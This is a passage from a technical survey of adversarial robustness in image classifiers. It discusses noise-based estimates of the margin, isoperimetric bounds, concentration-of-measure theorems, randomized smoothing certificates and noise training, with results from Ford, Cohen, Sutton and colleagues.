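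Suppose a linear network gives each training point a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for every other label. The weight vector for a label must then be perpendicular to the other $D - 1$ training points, which leaves only one direction. The labelled point's component in that direction is a single standard normal variable, although the point has length $\sqrt{D}$. The network therefore uses only a tiny, "compressed" part of the difference between the points. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation whose length does not depend on $D$ is enough to change the network's answer.

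For both classifiers, random noise must be about $\sqrt{D}$ times as long as a chosen perturbation to flip the prediction. The nearest-point classifier tolerates random noise of order $D$ and chosen perturbations of order $\sqrt{D}$, while the network tolerates random noise of order $\sqrt{D}$ and chosen perturbations of order 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that this gap cannot explain why networks are fragile, since the far more robust nearest-point classifier has the same gap.

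They extend the idea to nonlinear networks by comparing two paths. A straight path to the nearest point of another class changes the score gap at a rate of $\|\nabla g\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the path and the gradient of the gap. An attack that follows the gradient changes the gap at the full rate $\|\nabla g\|$. If the gradient has similar lengths along both paths, the attack's length is roughly the straight path's length times the average of $\cos\theta$. Isotropic noise changes the gap with standard deviation $s\|\nabla g\|$ to first order, regardless of $\theta$.

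The numerical tests on synthetic data used few dimensions. With $D = 12$, trained linear networks tolerated on average 0.365 times the perturbation that the nearest-point classifier did, compared with a predicted 0.328. This average covers only the 18 of 50 runs with perfect training accuracy and weights closely aligned with the theoretical ones, a selection that favoured agreement with the prediction. For ReLU networks with $D = 17$, successful attacks were about 15% as long as the vector that separates the classes, close to the measured cosine of 0.15.

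In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trace small margins to gradient descent. Their data form $k$ clusters with mutually perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt{D}$. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with $s = 1$, so the noise is about as long as the centre. They prove that gradient descent from small initial weights makes a two-layer ReLU network average the centres of each class instead of detecting each cluster separately.

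The averaged network decides by comparing $a_+ = \sum_{j\in +}\mu_j\cdot x$ with $a_- = \sum_{j\in -}\mu_j\cdot x$, where $\mu_j$ are the cluster centres. For an input from a positive cluster, $a_+ - a_-$ has mean $D$. The noise contributes an independent term with standard deviation $\sqrt{D}$ for each centre, or $\sqrt{kD}$ in total. The network therefore errs with probability close to

$$Q\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{kD}}\right) = Q\!\left(\sqrt{D/k}\right).$$

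An attacker can cause an error with a perturbation of length only about $\sqrt{D/k}$ by moving against all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones at once. With $D = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10$, a chosen perturbation of length 18 causes an error, while random noise of length 55 causes one about once in $10^{68}$ draws. A network with a separate unit for each cluster can tolerate chosen perturbations of order $\sqrt{D}$, so averaging reduces the margin by a factor of order $\sqrt{k}$.

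Li and colleagues also prove that the same kind of training finds a robust solution if the labels identify the individual clusters. Detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness, because a fragile network can also fit them perfectly. In experiments with ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with all ten labels resisted PGD attacks better than networks trained with two (odd versus even digits on MNIST, and five classes versus the other five on CIFAR-10). The theorem requires $D$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$. Averaging also appeared in the synthetic experiment, although its 3,072 dimensions were far too few to meet that requirement for ten clusters.

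## What a noise test reveals about the nearest error

An error here is an input that the classifier labels wrongly. The distance from a picture to its nearest error is hard to find, because an attack gives only an upper bound on it. It is easier to add random noise to the picture and count how often the prediction flips, so one might want to infer the distance from the flip rate. If the classifier labels the original picture correctly and the noise does not change the correct label, every noisy copy that flips the prediction is an error.

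### From a flip rate to a distance

Let $\Phi = 1 - Q$ be the standard normal distribution function. At a single flat boundary the flip rate is $p = Q(\tau/s)$, so

$$\tau = s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. Ford and colleagues use this example to show the role of dimension. In three dimensions the noise is usually shorter than 0.23, but for ImageNet-sized images its length is 39, or 167 times the distance.

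If none of $n$ noisy copies flips, the flip rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The formula turns this upper limit on the flip rate into a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error.

| Copies without a flip | Upper limit on the flip rate | Supported distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | $1.9s$ |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $3.4s$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | $4.5s$ |
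| 100,000,000 | 0.000003% | $5.4s$ |

The distance the test supports grows only like $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of noisy copies. For the ImageNet-size image with $s = 0.1$ and a boundary at distance 1, confirming the true distance would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ copies.

Stronger noise works better. If the experimenter raises $s$ until about 16% of copies flip, $s$ equals the margin, and 1,000 copies are enough to estimate it to within about 5%. But this requires the boundary to be flat over the whole length of the noise, which is $\sqrt{D}$ times the margin. For this picture, $s$ would have to be 1, the full range from black to white.

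If the decision boundary need not be flat, a test with no flips gives no lower limit on the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the only errors near the picture fill a ball of radius 1 that comes within 0.01 of it. Noise with $s = 0.1$ has length about 39, but it could land in that ball only if its length were at most about 2. By the lower-tail Chernoff bound, the probability of this is below $10^{-100{,}000}$.

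Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a linear model. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from the error rates in noise.

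An example from Ford and colleagues shows why estimating the margin requires counting flips to every class. At $s = 0.08$, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.19. An attack free to choose any class reached "indri" at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, 38% of noisy copies would be classified as "indri", but Ford and colleagues do not report the actual rate.

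Noise tests can also expose defences that do not work. Several published ImageNet defences had only made gradients useless to attackers, without moving the errors farther away, and Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But poor results under noise do not prove that a defence has failed. On MNIST, a network trained to resist small changes to each pixel did so, yet at $s = 0.3$ it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, while an ordinary network classified 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a departure from linearity, since the network seems to have learned to threshold pixel values.

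### Errors near noisy copies

The same distance appears in a theorem that makes no assumption about the boundary. Let $E$ be any set of errors, and let $p < \tfrac12$ be the probability that a noisy copy $x + \delta$ falls into it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that for every $t \ge 0$

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{distance from } x+\delta \text{ to } E \le t\bigr) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{s} - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right),$$

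with equality when $E$ is a half-space. Setting $t = s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ makes the right side $\tfrac12$, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$.

This inequality is similar to the isoperimetric inequality in the plane, where a disc has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Among all error sets that the noise hits with probability $p$, a half-space has the smallest share of noisy copies within distance $t$ of an error.

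With $s = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, half of the noisy copies therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, and 99% lie within 0.47, regardless of the dimension or the network. Keeping noisy copies far from errors requires extremely low error rates. For example, at $s = 0.6$, a median distance of 5 requires an error rate below about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.

Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this bound. For each test picture, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD on each copy and took the median distance. The medians were already close to the bound, so they concluded that a network could hardly become more robust around noisy pictures without making fewer errors in noise. But PGD can overestimate distances, so the true medians may be farther below the bound than the measured ones.

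The inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from noisy copies, not from the clean picture. Suppose that a classifier labels an ImageNet-size picture correctly and makes errors only outside a ball of radius 38.96 around it. Noise with $s = 0.1$ has a typical length of 38.80 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so it leaves the ball in 1% of draws. The median noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, within the inequality's limit of 0.23, but the clean picture is 38.96 from the nearest error. Showing that the clean picture is also close to an error requires evidence about the shape of the boundary, such as Ford and colleagues' attacks on clean pictures.

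### Theorems that place errors near most inputs

Some theorems do cover clean inputs, but they replace the noise distribution with assumptions about the data. Shafahi and colleagues, whose scaling argument for copied pixels appeared earlier, also proved such a result for inputs in the unit cube $[0,1]^D$. The probability density of class $i$ must be at most $U_i$, and the classifier must assign that class to no more than half of the cube. A random input of class $i$ is then misclassified, or has an adversarial perturbation of length at most $\ell$, with probability at least

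$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\ell^2}}{2\pi\ell}.$$

This is the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a misprint in the published theorem.

The bound follows from the Gaussian inequality. Applying $\Phi$ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The inputs that the classifier does not assign to class $i$ fill at least half of the cube, so the part of the cube farther than $\ell$ from them has volume at most

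$$Q\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\ell\right) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\pi\ell^2}}{2\pi\ell}.$$

Multiplying this volume by the largest density $U_i$ bounds the probability that an input of class $i$ lies there.

For a class spread uniformly over the cube, $U_i = 1$, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs in any dimension.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) starts from the classifier's errors on clean data instead. It assumes that the error rate is not zero and that the data distribution has strong concentration of measure: every set with at least half of the probability must have nearly all inputs close to it. An error set that is not too small then expands to half of the probability within a short distance, and to almost all of it within a little more. For uniform data in the cube, the map used above gives

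$$\Pr(\text{an error lies within } \ell) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\ell - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right),$$

where $p$ is now the error rate on clean data. With a 1% error rate, 99% of inputs are within 1.86 of an error.

Real pictures do not fill the cube evenly. If the pictures of a class occupy a volume of only $e^{-\lambda D}$, its largest density is at least $e^{\lambda D}$, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information unless $\ell$ is at least about $\sqrt{\lambda D/\pi}$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with their principal directions. The average over classes rose with resolution:

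| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For Food-30 at 64 × 64 pixels, the theorem would apply only to perturbations longer than about 77, but the attacks on ResNet50 at that resolution succeeded with perturbations shorter than 2.

The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. Estimating each box requires more pictures than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded each class to at least 30,000 pictures by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. Pictures of 96 × 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and a sample of about 30,000 makes the box too thin in its narrowest directions. But $\lambda$ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to explain the observed attacks.

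Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues, which shows that a robust classifier requires at least one class to be confined to a small volume. This confinement is not enough by itself, and Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated, which is very hard to check for real pictures. These results leave open whether adversarial examples are avoidable. Ford and colleagues' argument about noisy copies avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

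### Randomized smoothing

A noise test can provide a guarantee for a clean picture if one changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. At an input $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to assign to $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is isotropic Gaussian noise. Let $p_1$ be the probability of that class and $p_2$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than

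$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

changes the prediction of $g$. With two classes, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ and $R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. If the base classifier changes its answer in a fraction $p$ of draws, this is the flat-boundary distance $s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ again.

The proof looks for the base classifier that a given perturbation $r$ would harm most. The perturbation moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x + r$, which multiplies the probability density at the point $x + v$ by

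$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r\cdot v}{s^2} - \frac{\|r\|^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

This factor increases with $r \cdot v$. In the worst case, the points that $f$ assigns to the top class are those with the smallest factors, so they form a half-space on the far side from the attacker's direction. Its boundary lies at distance $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ from $x$ along $r$. After the shift, the probability of the top class is

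$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \frac{\|r\|}{s}\right),$$

which remains above $\tfrac12$ as long as $\|r\| < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$.

The proof holds for any shape of $f$'s boundary. $R$ is also the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify, because $f$ could be the half-space, whose smoothed version changes its prediction just beyond $R$.

The guarantee covers $g$, not $f$. In the earlier example, $f$ is wrong in a small ball 0.01 from the picture, but the noise almost never enters the ball, so the ball doesn't affect the majority vote. If $f$ is linear, $g$ and $f$ are the same classifier and $R$ equals the margin, so smoothing doesn't improve robustness. When the boundary is flat, certifying a larger radius requires training that moves the boundary farther from the picture.

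Cohen and colleagues reported these ImageNet results in 2019. Certified accuracy is the approximate percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated length. The agreement column gives the value of $p_1$ that guarantees this radius even if the classifier assigns all the remaining draws to one other class.

| Certified radius | $s$ | Noise length | Agreement needed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
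| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97 | 97.7% | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 97.7% | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 99.997% | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 388 | 99.87% | 12% | 44% |

A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by the full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each, so the certified perturbations are small. Even the largest is less than a hundredth as long as the noise.

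Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, which also hides more of the picture's content. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise per pixel. In the copied-pixel example, a classifier that averages each $b \times b$ block tolerates an $s$ that is $b$ times larger, so the certified radius grows by a factor of $b$ at the same accuracy.

### How many noisy copies a certificate needs

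Sutton and colleagues argue that methods of this kind, including randomized smoothing, are inefficient in high dimensions. Flips at a flat boundary become exponentially rare as $D$ grows, so an algorithm would need exponentially many noisy copies to expect even one. They infer that reliable detection or defence requires computation that grows exponentially with $D$.

That objection is sound for a random search for the base classifier's errors, but a smoothing certificate needs only a lower limit on $p_1$, which can be obtained without any flips from a run of copies that all receive the same label. Once the candidate class is fixed, 10,000 agreeing copies are enough to certify a radius of $3.4s$ with 95% confidence in any dimension. At $s = 0.25$, 131 agreeing copies are enough to certify a radius of 0.5.

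If the total noise length stays fixed as the dimension grows, the number of agreeing copies needed again grows exponentially. With $\sigma = 10$, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes about 1,100 agreeing copies at CIFAR-10 size and about $10^{84}$ at ImageNet size, because $s$ falls from 0.18 to 0.026. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by choosing $s$ directly, which makes the noise 97 units long for the smallest radius in their table. The hard part is then training a base classifier that still recognises pictures under so much noise.

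### Training with random noise

Sutton and colleagues tested whether such training makes an ordinary classifier less vulnerable. They retrained their CIFAR-10 networks for nine pairs of classes, adding fresh noise to every picture during training but none during testing. They drew the noise either from a ball of radius 3.2, 16 or 32 or from a cube sized to give noise vectors of about the same length. The table shows results on test pictures for noise from the ball, averaged over the nine pairs. Results for the cube were similar.

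| Noise length in training | Test accuracy | Attack succeeded | Mean attack length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Training with the strongest noise lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points and left the share of successful attacks unchanged. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training with noise greatly reduces accuracy but has little effect on vulnerability. They add that the slight increase in attack length may be a selection effect, because a less accurate network misclassifies many pictures near the boundary, and the experiment attacks only pictures the network classifies correctly.

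The measurements are not sensitive enough to show that margins stayed the same. Because the attacks could have a length of up to 5, most pictures would still count as vulnerable if every margin doubled. Training with light noise may also have made the attack's single gradient a better guide to the boundary, which would shorten the attacks without moving the boundary closer. Using the iterative PGD attack, Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise increased the average distance to the nearest error, though less than adversarial training did.

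The loss of accuracy also depends on the training procedure. Noise from a high-dimensional ball nearly always has almost the maximum length, so Sutton and colleagues' networks were practically never trained on clean pictures. Ford and colleagues instead drew a new noise scale for each picture, uniformly between zero and a maximum. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 75.9% to 74.2% with a maximum of $s = 0.4$, and to 72.4% with a maximum of 0.8.

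Smoothing depends on accuracy on noisy pictures, which is harder to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at $s = 0.15$, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. At $s = 0.25$, test accuracy was 62.2%.

Better performance under isotropic noise does not necessarily carry over to other changes. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may assume perturbations unlike the natural changes in the data. In Ford and colleagues' tests, training with noise of up to $s = 0.4$ reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 24% under the most severe fog and from 86% to 18% under the most severe change of contrast.
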